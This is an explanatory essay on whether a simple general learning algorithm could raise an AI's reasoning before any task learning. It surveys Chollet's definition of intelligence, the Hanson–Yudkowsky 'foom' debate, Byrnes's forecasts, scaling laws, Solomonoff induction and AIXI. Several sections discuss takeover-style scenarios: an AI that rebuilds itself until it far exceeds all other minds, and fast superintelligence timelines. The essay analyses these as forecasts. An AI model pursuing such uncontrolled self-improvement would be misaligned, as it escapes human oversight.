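# Could a single general learning algorithm make an AI more intelligent before it learns any task?

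## What would it mean for an AI to get smarter before it learns any task?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers write a learning procedure and a computer system uses it to work out how to do a task from data or from trial and error. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, gained most of their ability from very broad collections of text and from practice on particular kinds of task. It is at least conceivable that one simple, general learning algorithm might instead raise an AI's ability to reason first, with no data from any particular domain, so that the AI would afterwards learn every task faster. The AI would be like a new employee who knows nothing about the trade but learns it in two weeks because she reasons well.

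A *learning algorithm* is the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data or reward, as distinct from what it has learned. Gradient descent, for instance, makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) to reduce its error, and it works the same way whether the network is learning to translate German or to recognise cats. A mind's *architecture* is its overall design, which in a chess player includes her working memory. Its *content* is the many specific facts, routines and modules it contains, such as the openings she knows by heart. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether architecture or content does more to make a mind powerful.

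*Task skill* is performance on one kind of task, however the system acquired it. A pocket calculator, for example, is very skilled at long division. *Abstract intelligence* is the ability to reason and to learn new tasks efficiently in any domain, as when someone hears the rules of an unfamiliar card game and plays it decently by the third hand. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one thing on learning or doing another. It is near when the tasks are similar (Spanish helps with Italian) and far when they are not (chess might or might not help with algebra). *Inductive bias* is what makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. For example, a learner with a bias towards simple rules guesses 8 after seeing 2, 4, 6, although endlessly many other rules produce the same three numbers.

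Two training methods account for most of what current language models can do. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is". In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward, as when a model writes a program and automatic tests score the result. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they wanted all of it. They do have to choose what to train on with RL, and he had heard that every company has teams that keep building new practice environments to add to the mix. Building these environments is very different from improving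 a model's reasoning before it learns any task.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a hard test doesn't show that an AI is intelligent, even though it is fairly good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability, which they could also have used to learn other things. A chess program may have become good at chess through a method that works for nothing else.

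Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, after allowing for its priors (what was built in at the start), its experience (how much data or practice it received) and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the test. His formal version separates two things that people often conflate, the "intelligent system" and the "skill program" it produces to respond to the situations in a task. During training, the system generates a program, the program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates itself and generates another program. For the evaluation, the last program is frozen and tested on new situations without the system. The test score measures that program's skill, but intelligence in Chollet's sense is a property of the process that made the program, so judging it also requires knowing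 what went into that process.

Developers can make a system more skilled without improving its learning process, either by writing the solution in by hand, as with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more data. Chollet's extreme example of the second is a lookup table that stores past situations with a suitable action for each and, in a new situation, retrieves the action for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, such a table can "solve" any video game, yet it hardly generalises. A real example from the time was OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. The machine-learning systems Chollet criticised in 2019 are long out of date,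 but his point about where skill comes from doesn't depend on them.

In Sutskever's version, one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models resembled the first, only more so. To see the difference between the students, one would have to know how long each had practised or have both learn something new, because a programming contest between them would not reveal it.

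In these terms, a change to an AI makes it smarter before it learns any task if the changed system ends up with more skill than an unchanged copy after both have had the same experience. The comparison has to cover a wide range of tasks that neither the two systems nor their developers had seen before. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning test descended from the one in Chollet's paper, applies the same standard to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

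Chollet's account supports the hypothesis less than this may suggest. He ties intelligence to a scope of tasks and regards "universal" intelligence as an unsound goal. He also holds that people learn quickly because they are born with assumptions, so "before any task" cannot mean "before any assumptions". He counts assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence. Others are knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects persist, and a fair test has to control for them. He concedes that the boundary between the two kinds is partly a matter of choice. For example, the brain's machinery for navigating a flat space could count as either.

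### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis makes three claims, about simplicity, separability and order. People who find evidence for one easily take it as support for all three.

*Simplicity* is the claim that a short algorithm is enough for general learning, however large or untidy the things it learns. The essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two kinds of intelligence. A "compact" intelligence handles every real-world domain with one process that is not itself an assembly of narrower ones, so better prediction in one domain reliably brings better prediction in others. An "ensemble" intelligence combines many narrow processes and has to learn each domain separately. A commenter pointed out an intermediate case, a system that needs special-purpose processes but can build them as required. Improving how it builds them would help in every new domain, whereas improving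 its chess process would probably help only with chess. The process that does the building could be short even if the processes it builds are not, so finding specialised parts in a finished mind would not refute simplicity.

A single procedure would be evidence for simplicity if it reached high skill in unrelated domains from modest amounts of data, without a designer changing it or adding parts for each one. The limit on data matters most, because Chollet's lookup table is also short and can learn anything, given enough examples. The evidence would count against simplicity if every new domain needed its own hand-built machinery, or if the procedure learned efficiently only after someone built in assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space, as Chollet recommends.

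*Separability* is the claim that reasoning can exist apart from domain knowledge. It would be supported if a system that knows almost no medicine could reason about a case as well as a knowledgeable one when both are given the relevant facts. It would also be supported if a model still reasoned well after engineers removed many of its stored facts. If reasoning declined wherever knowledge did, that would be evidence against the claim.

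Everyday examples don't cleanly separate intelligence from knowledge. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, advises judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows, and compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop. Beth studies a map, which makes her slower on the familiar trips but far better at driving anywhere else. This illustrates flexible learning, but Beth's advantage comes from knowing the town in a better form, and it would not help her in another town unless she was also good at reading maps. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, makes a related objection to the idea of a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to reason but drops most of the facts. He doubts that more knowledge can be fully separated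 from more intelligence. He thinks a version of himself who was equally smart in the abstract but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

*Order* is the claim that developers can improve an AI's reasoning first and that this then speeds up all later learning. The natural test is to take two otherwise identical learners, give one an early stage of training with no domain data, and then train both on the same varied tasks. The claim would be supported if the prepared learner needed fewer examples on nearly all the tasks, including those unlike the early exercises, and if this saved more resources than the early stage used. A benefit only on tasks resembling the early exercises would be near transfer, which would not be enough to support the claim. The claim would look weaker still if the benefit faded as later training grew longer, or if the preparation made some tasks harder to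 learn.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a short algorithm could produce reasoning only by learning from a whole library, simplicity would be true but order would be false. Order would also be false if engineers could strip a knowledgeable model down to its reasoning, but the model could have learned to reason only by acquiring that knowledge. Separability would still be true in that case. An early stage might also work only with elaborate machinery, which would make simplicity false. Order does depend on separability, because reasoning that arrives before domain knowledge has to exist without it for at least a while. Faster learning doesn't prove that a model can reason, since an early stage could simply give the weights a better starting point for any later training, which would be useful but less interesting.

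### Fixed and growing savings

"Learns faster" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose a learner's error after *n* examples is *c·n*^(−*a*), where *c* is a constant and the exponent *a* sets how steeply the error falls. It then needs (*c/e*)^(1/*a*) examples to reach a target error *e*. To illustrate with invented numbers, we can start with *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.25 and compare halving *c* with raising *a* to 0.5.

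| Target error | Examples needed at the start | With *c* halved | With *a* raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 625 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 6,250,000 | 10,000 |

Halving *c* cuts the examples needed by a factor of 16 at every target, which is a *fixed saving*. Raising *a* cuts them by a factor of 16 at an error of 0.25, 100 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01. This is a *growing saving*, and it is largest where learning is hardest. Only the higher exponent makes a better learner in the strong sense. The two improvements have the same effect at an error of 0.25, so an experiment that stopped there would not distinguish them. A head start would help less than either. An early stage that replaced 5,000 examples would halve the work of reaching 0.1 but make no practical difference at 0.01.

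Real learning curves often have roughly this shape, usually with a floor below which the error cannot fall. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on increasingly large subsets of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, which makes 0.25 a realistic starting value and 0.5 an ambitious one. Better architectures and optimisers (the rules that turn errors into changes of the weights) lowered the constant but did not change the exponent. The fixed saving from a lower constant can still be large. At the exponent of 0.128 they measured for translation, halving the constant would, by the same formula, reduce the data needed by a factor of about 225.

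Researchers now disagree about whether anything changes the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models share a data exponent of about one third. They attribute it to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and expect changes of architecture or data to affect only the constants, though they call this a hypothesis that needs further checking. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) is consistent with this hypothesis. Its formula, with one shared exponent and a separate efficiency multiplier for each optimiser, predicted the losses of a larger model with less than half the error of separately fitted curves. However, Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, raised an exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimiser in a simplified mathematical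 model of learning. That exponent described gains from model size rather than data, and they leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the saving grows with scale in real language models. The researchers added layers to a network partway through training and fitted a separate recipe for scaling up each design. They suggest that earlier studies of such growth may have missed the effect because they had not focused on design-specific scaling. Compared with a standard model, the growing one needed 1.55 times less computation at a budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. The fitted curves project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25, so the saving grows slowly, from 1.8 to 2.7 as the budget increases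 more than 8,000 times. This saving is in computation, whereas the order claim is about how many examples a prepared learner needs on tasks it has never seen.

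## Why do people disagree about whether intelligence has a simple core?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They argued about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a single AI becoming far more intelligent than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. They debated it again in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014 after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Much of their disagreement depended on whether improving some small part of a mind would make the mind better at everything.

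### Many modules or a few insights

Hanson thinks intelligence has no simple core. In his view, "intelligence" is just the name for being good at many mental tasks, and people are good at them because evolution gave the brain many useful modules. Most tasks use several modules at once. A system that did well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules, and a much better system would need thousands of better ones. He says an AI that was much better at learning would likewise have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which would be very hard for one small project to achieve.

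Hanson compares intelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson also never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

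Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has 1,000 modules and a team can improve 20 of them a year. The team would need 50 years to improve them all, and its rivals would be selling their own improvements in the meantime. But if one learning procedure builds all 1,000 modules, a team can improve every module by improving the procedure and running it again.

Yudkowsky thought real minds were more like the second case. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them were really important. His example of an insight was the Bayes net, a method for representing which things depend on which and updating beliefs about them. An AI that knows to look for causes can use this method on both engines and epidemics, so the insight isn't tied to one subject. He also thought a good enough design could acquire its own content, and pointed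 out that humans had overtaken animals whose ancestors had been practising their skills for millions of years longer.

Hanson summarised the live debate in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting powerful insights and answered each one.

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson reports it | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. | Mating patterns, abilities that help one another or overall brain chemistry could explain this. |
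| Humans make many specific errors in reasoning. | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, so cheaper computing would reduce errors without any new design. |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees. | Humans had language and could accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists. | Neither can people with low IQs, and there is little reason to think they lack a special architecture. |
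| The invention of science brought progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and brains didn't change. |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. |

Most of these replies offer another explanation for the same fact, which weakens Yudkowsky's case but doesn't show that he was wrong. Hanson's evidence for his own view came from the history of technology, where most of the value comes from many small innovations. He added that new AI architectures had mostly rearranged old ones, and that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

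He still held this view eight years later, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He said that academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence, but living things and industries improve through many small changes. His most concrete evidence was that in every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations, so no field seems to depend on a handful of breakthroughs. This is fairly weak evidence, because citations measure how researchers assign credit, and a paper that transformed a system could receive only a few times more citations than one that made a minor improvement. Hanson said he might change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences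 between human brains and those of other primates.

### Can a simple algorithm produce a complicated mind?

In the 2011 debate, Hanson cited the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who had argued, against the linguist Noam Chomsky, that language has no simple, elegant theory and that a system has to get many messy details right. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on a personal wiki, objects that this conflates the source code a designer writes with the model the system learns by running it. An engineer can write gradient descent in a few lines, but a network trained with it may contain billions of weights that nobody fully understands.

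This seems to me the best reply to Hanson, because he infers how hard it is to make a mind from what a finished one contains. That inference works only if there is "no master trick to learning or producing content", as a remark from the debate quoted by Issawiki puts it.

However, the reply shows only that a simple algorithm could produce a complicated mind, not that one does. Yudkowsky could point to a baby as an example of one that does, since it starts out knowing very little and becomes an adult who can do thousands of things. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits a lot of content, including information about what to pay attention to, and that adults then explicitly teach it. On this view, a learner needs a lot of content, in addition to its architecture, to make sense of raw data.

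The strength of this answer depends on how much content the baby starts with, and Issawiki asks for a figure in bytes. The size of the human genome limits that amount. Teaching is a weaker objection to simplicity, because an AI could also have teachers or read what people have written. But it is a problem for the order claim if the algorithm can reason well only after years of instruction about the world.

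The two men's terms also make the dispute harder to settle. Hanson defined content as a system's small, modular features, and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. Under these definitions, it is unclear whether a larger dataset or a faster computer counts as content or architecture. In the debate, "content" sometimes meant facts that programmers had entered by hand and sometimes included everything a mind learns for itself. A simple algorithm that has to learn for a long time before it becomes clever could therefore count as a success for either architecture or content, depending on which meaning one uses.

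### How their predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was clearly right in one of his disagreements with Hanson, which was about Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson admired Cyc, but Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of success. He suggested replacing its English words with meaningless symbols and seeing what Cyc could still do, because he thought the English made it seem to understand far more than it did. Today's leading AI systems don't use Cyc's database. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson had already acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

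Hanson predicted the importance of computing power much better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as clever as a human's, and that even one from 1996 might be enough. Hanson wrote in 2011 that future AIs would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". The following year, researchers trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, which would have greatly surprised anyone who had believed Yudkowsky.

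The two also disagreed about whether AI projects would be able to use one another's discoveries. Yudkowsky saw many incompatible designs in 2008 and expected an improvement to one AI to stay with that AI. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in earlier technologies once people found out what worked. Most developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can now help with translation, speech and images, whoever discovered it. It is less clear how easily two separately trained models can exchange what they have learned.

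It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about human knowledge. When AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people's accumulated skill counts for little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to do such things. Language models are far more general, and they learned from a large share of everything people have written. Yet Yudkowsky has also claimed that GPT-3, an early large language model, supports his view, because a fairly simple design worked across more subjects than even he had argued for. That prediction is hard to find in the original debate, although it fits the spirit of what he said better than it fits Hanson's position.

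Readers who have tried to score the debate have come out on both sides, because language models give each side some evidence. Developers train them with a short learning procedure, which counts against the view that each ability needs its own engineering. But the procedure needs a huge amount of human content and hardware before it produces anything impressive, and some people who believed in a simple core expected a clever program on a home computer to be enough. I think language models support the weak form of the simplicity claim. They give less support to the stronger version from the previous section, which requires a simple procedure to learn from modest amounts of data.

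### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models need so much data and computing because they use the wrong algorithm. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for it with more computing and much laborious research on particular abilities. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. People used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed on the savannah.

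Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant to explain what is missing. He expects a language model's developers to prepare it for the job by collecting emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners work out how to run a restaurant without such preparation, and Byrnes expects a future AI to do the same with any job. For instance, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency if the subject had never come up in training, but after a day of reading and experimenting, it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

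This is very close to the employee who doesn't know the trade but learns it quickly. However, Byrnes doesn't claim that his AI could reason before it had learned about anything. It would start from random weights and slowly work up to a human level of understanding. If he is right, intelligence has a simple core, but it remains open whether an AI could become more intelligent before it learns any task.

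One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible, but there are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof could still be short, since many proofs are elegant once someone has found them. These examples make it plausible that a simple algorithm could remain undiscovered, but they aren't evidence that one exists, so the argument depends almost entirely on evidence about the cortex.

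Language models might also become superintelligent before anyone finds the missing algorithm. Byrnes believes they never will, but says he won't argue for that belief in the essay. If language models discover the algorithm themselves, he thinks the period after the discovery will still be the one to worry about. Readers who expect language models to keep improving have little reason to accept his conclusion, and he estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety expect this.

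In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* on the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he had stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because a chess program can keep getting better at chess without becoming more general. He admitted that he would probably have underestimated what language models could do by then, but he still expected a permanent limit. He imagined sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a similar position invented science and built a world economy, and he doubted that the models would.

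Byrnes reasons that a language model can work with a new concept while it is in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take into account at once. But to build a whole science, the model would have to keep adding good new ideas to its weights and then build on those. He thinks a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and become worse over time. A commenter on the interview replied that this might not happen if the models ran real experiments, had people review the results and trained only on the finished work.

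Nobody can carry out the sealed-box test, but Byrnes also proposed a smaller one. He imagined spending a year inventing a strange programming language and putting none of it on the internet, and he guessed that a coding model would be worse at using the language than he was. Researchers could run tests like this, and the results would be better evidence about language models' ability to learn than another score on familiar kinds of programming. But even if a model clearly failed, that would not show that a simple alternative exists.

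### Objections from his readers

Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* think AI researchers have already found the simple core and that it is deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on a lot of data. One lists several newer designs that match the transformer without substantially exceeding it. If different designs perform about the same, then the details of design probably don't matter much, and most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the designs might share a limit because they all take the same general approach. The comparison can't settle this, since it includes only neural networks trained in broadly similar ways.

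Others object to using the brain as evidence for simplicity, because it looks much more complicated than a language model. Byrnes thinks people tend to overstate how complicated it is. A more interesting objection comes from a commenter who accepts his claim about the cortex but asks how many ideas the brain's learning algorithm contains. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful enough to spread, so the algorithm probably combines a number of innovations that were useful separately. The commenter suggests 20 as an example and notes that the genome has plenty of room for that many. An AI with only a few of them might be very expensive to run or no cleverer than an unskilled worker, and each further innovation could take researchers a long time to find.

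Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the parts wouldn't do anything impressive that language models can't already do, so by the time people noticed it, the work would be almost finished. Another commenter defended him by comparing the AI to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that nothing moved until the last piece was in place. The evolutionary argument isn't decisive either, as its author admits, since one of the 20 innovations could account for most of the benefit.

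Even if the algorithm requires 20 innovations, that would be much closer to Yudkowsky's ten insights than to Hanson's thousands of modules. Each innovation would help the system learn in general, so the algorithm would still be simple in the sense that matters for the hypothesis. The number of innovations would mainly affect how long it takes to find the algorithm.

### Sudden or gradual progress

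Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve follows from his view of what intelligence is. Hanson summarizes the argument fairly in *Debating Yudkowsky*. In this scenario, a team discovers a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI finds the next insight faster than all the other teams combined, rebuilds itself to use it, and repeats this until it is extremely good at thinking. It still knows almost nothing, but within a few weeks it learns more than the rest of the world knows. This is an extreme version of the idea that an AI could become smarter first and learn tasks afterwards.

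Byrnes expects something just as sudden but thinks the AI wouldn't have to improve itself. Once developers understood the core, their AI would be good at everything, including AI research, so the dangerous change would already have happened. He guesses that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years. After it first looked relevant to general intelligence, developers would need at most 30 person-years of further work, over zero to two years, to make it superintelligent. He also expects it to need about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

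Hanson thinks intelligence depends on many modules, so he expects much more gradual progress. In his view, each improvement helps with some tasks, and the team behind it usually sells access, so others can build on it. Better software may speed up the whole economy a great deal without putting one project far ahead of the rest. His interview with AI Impacts shows how much this matters for forecasts. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average and depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead takes a very large number of small steps, it will arrive fairly close to the 200-year mark, and the chance of it arriving next year is almost zero.

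Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The progress of language models since then makes this look like a serious overestimate. But he could still be right that AI advances in small steps, because progress can be both fast and smooth.

A simple core wouldn't guarantee sudden progress either. One of Byrnes's critics points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research and huge amounts of computing. The critic expects any new method to work badly at first and to need far more computation than the brain, so developers would combine it with language models and run it on their largest clusters. The critic also expects somebody to use such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

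Byrnes doubts that combining the methods would help. A language model learns largely by imitation, so training on what people say in a certain situation makes the model more likely to say the same thing. A clever person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a module that made her repeat it would get in the way of understanding. His critic answers that people learn a lot from one another's example, whatever one calls it, and that developers would find some way to use the data.

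The same critic gives a 3% chance that, before any larger group has built powerful AI, a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. They give about 10% to a less extreme surprise, in which AI makes a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research. They count the huge investment in AI so far as modest evidence for the gradual view, which predicted it. These probabilities are one person's guesses, and the critic says the 3% isn't very stable.

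If the core exists, the price of hardware probably won't delay it for long. The critic estimates very roughly that a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Byrnes estimates that training would take about a fifteenth as many operations, which would cost around $13,000 at the 2025 price.

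## Does mathematics allow one algorithm to learn everything?

A short, completely general learning algorithm exists in theory. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. It starts with no knowledge of any domain and can learn to predict any pattern that a computer program could produce. No computer can run it, but it shows how much an ideal learner could learn from its data, and it allows some exact calculations of how much preparation helps.

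### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method represents everything the learner has observed as one long string of symbols, and every explanation as a program that prints the string.

1. Take every program that prints the data so far, whatever it would print afterwards.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the programs that would print it. The symbol's share of the total is its probability.
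4. When the real next symbol arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and repeat.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to show why the weights matter. The sequence fits the rule "add 2", which makes the next number 10, but it also fits the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48, which makes the next number 58. Suppose that the program for "add 2" takes 30 bits and the program for the formula takes 45 (both lengths are invented). The shorter program then gets 2^15, or 32,768, times as much weight. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give 10 a probability of about 99.997%. It would still give the longer program some weight, so if 58 came next, it would switch to that program.

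A weight of 2^(−length) is also the chance of producing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The total weight of the programs that print some data *x* is therefore the chance that a computer fed with random bits would print *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

(The sum leaves out copies of a program that differ only in useless bits at the end.)

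How quickly this predictor learns depends on the *Kolmogorov complexity* of whatever produces the data, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A thousand random digits have high complexity, because no program for them is much shorter than the digits themselves. If *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the true source *μ*, then

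Σ E[*h*(*t*)] ≤ *K*(*μ*) · ln 2

where *h*(*t*) is the squared distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones at step *t*, E stands for the average over what the source might produce, and the sum runs over all steps for ever. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the errors add up to at most about 69, however long the sequence becomes, so they must shrink towards zero. Solomonoff proved the first bound of this kind 14 years after publishing the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

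The true source *μ* is one of the explanations in the mixture, with a weight of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so the mixture always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that the true source gives them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call this property dominance in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The proof depends on it, and the logarithm of the fraction gives the bound.

No computer can carry out this procedure. It would have to add up the contributions of infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify those programs. A computer can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how close its estimate is.

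Even this predictor has a bias, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any string, however complicated, one can design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such languages by assuming that a short program can translate between any two "natural" ones, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a string's complexity in the two languages differs by at most 1,000 bits. That difference could matter a lot when a learner has seen only a few lines of text, but it is negligible once the learner has read a library.

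### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) extends Solomonoff's idea from a predictor to an agent that acts. This agent, AIXI, receives observations and a numerical reward after each action. It weights every environment it could be in by the environment's simplicity and its fit with everything that has happened so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

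Legg and Hutter later turned the same idea into a measure. They define intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ*

Here *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, which they cap at 1. Simple environments count for more, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest possible score:

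Υ(AIXI) = max Υ(*π*), over all agents *π*

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude agent scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeating the best one. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very well compared with some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

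AIXI is the purest version of the idea that an AI could be intelligent before it learns any task. It knows nothing when it starts, its definition takes a few lines, and no agent has a higher score. But it would still have to learn. AIXI would be a poor doctor on its first day in a hospital, because it could not know about human bodies before observing anything that depended on them, although it would need very little evidence to learn about them.

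This algorithm needs unlimited computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a version that Hutter designed to run within limits. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs every program that passed and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest guaranteed reward. If the programs can be up to 100 bits long (about 12 characters of text), there could be around 10^30 of them to run each time.

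Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing costs out of their definition. They argue that a rat that could solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but it means that AIXI's score does not show whether a short algorithm could reason well on a real computer. No one can calculate the score exactly, either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

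Researchers also disagree about the weights. Changing the programming language can change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If the real world did not favour simple explanations, a high score would not guarantee success in it.

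### No free lunch

Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learners are equally good on examples they haven't seen. Suppose a program has studied thousands of photographs and must now label three new ones as cats or dogs. There are eight possible sets of correct labels. Whatever the program answers, one of the eight matches its answer on all three photographs, three match on two, three match on one and one matches on none. If all eight are equally likely, the program gets half the labels right on average, and so would a program that always answered "dog". Wolpert and William Macready published a corresponding result for search in 1997, showing that no method of looking for good solutions beats another when averaged over all problems.

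These *no-free-lunch theorems* depend on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. In such a world, nobody could learn from past experience what will happen in the future, for example that fire will burn them. People often cite the theorems as proof that every kind of problem needs its own specialised learner, which would refute the simplicity claim, but the theorems don't show this for a world where people can learn from experience.

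In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain that this assumption is odd because averaging over all problems means averaging almost entirely over noise. Almost all strings of bits have no pattern. The chance that a randomly chosen string can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter is at most about one in 500,000. They showed that real data are very different by using trained networks to compress the labels in several datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

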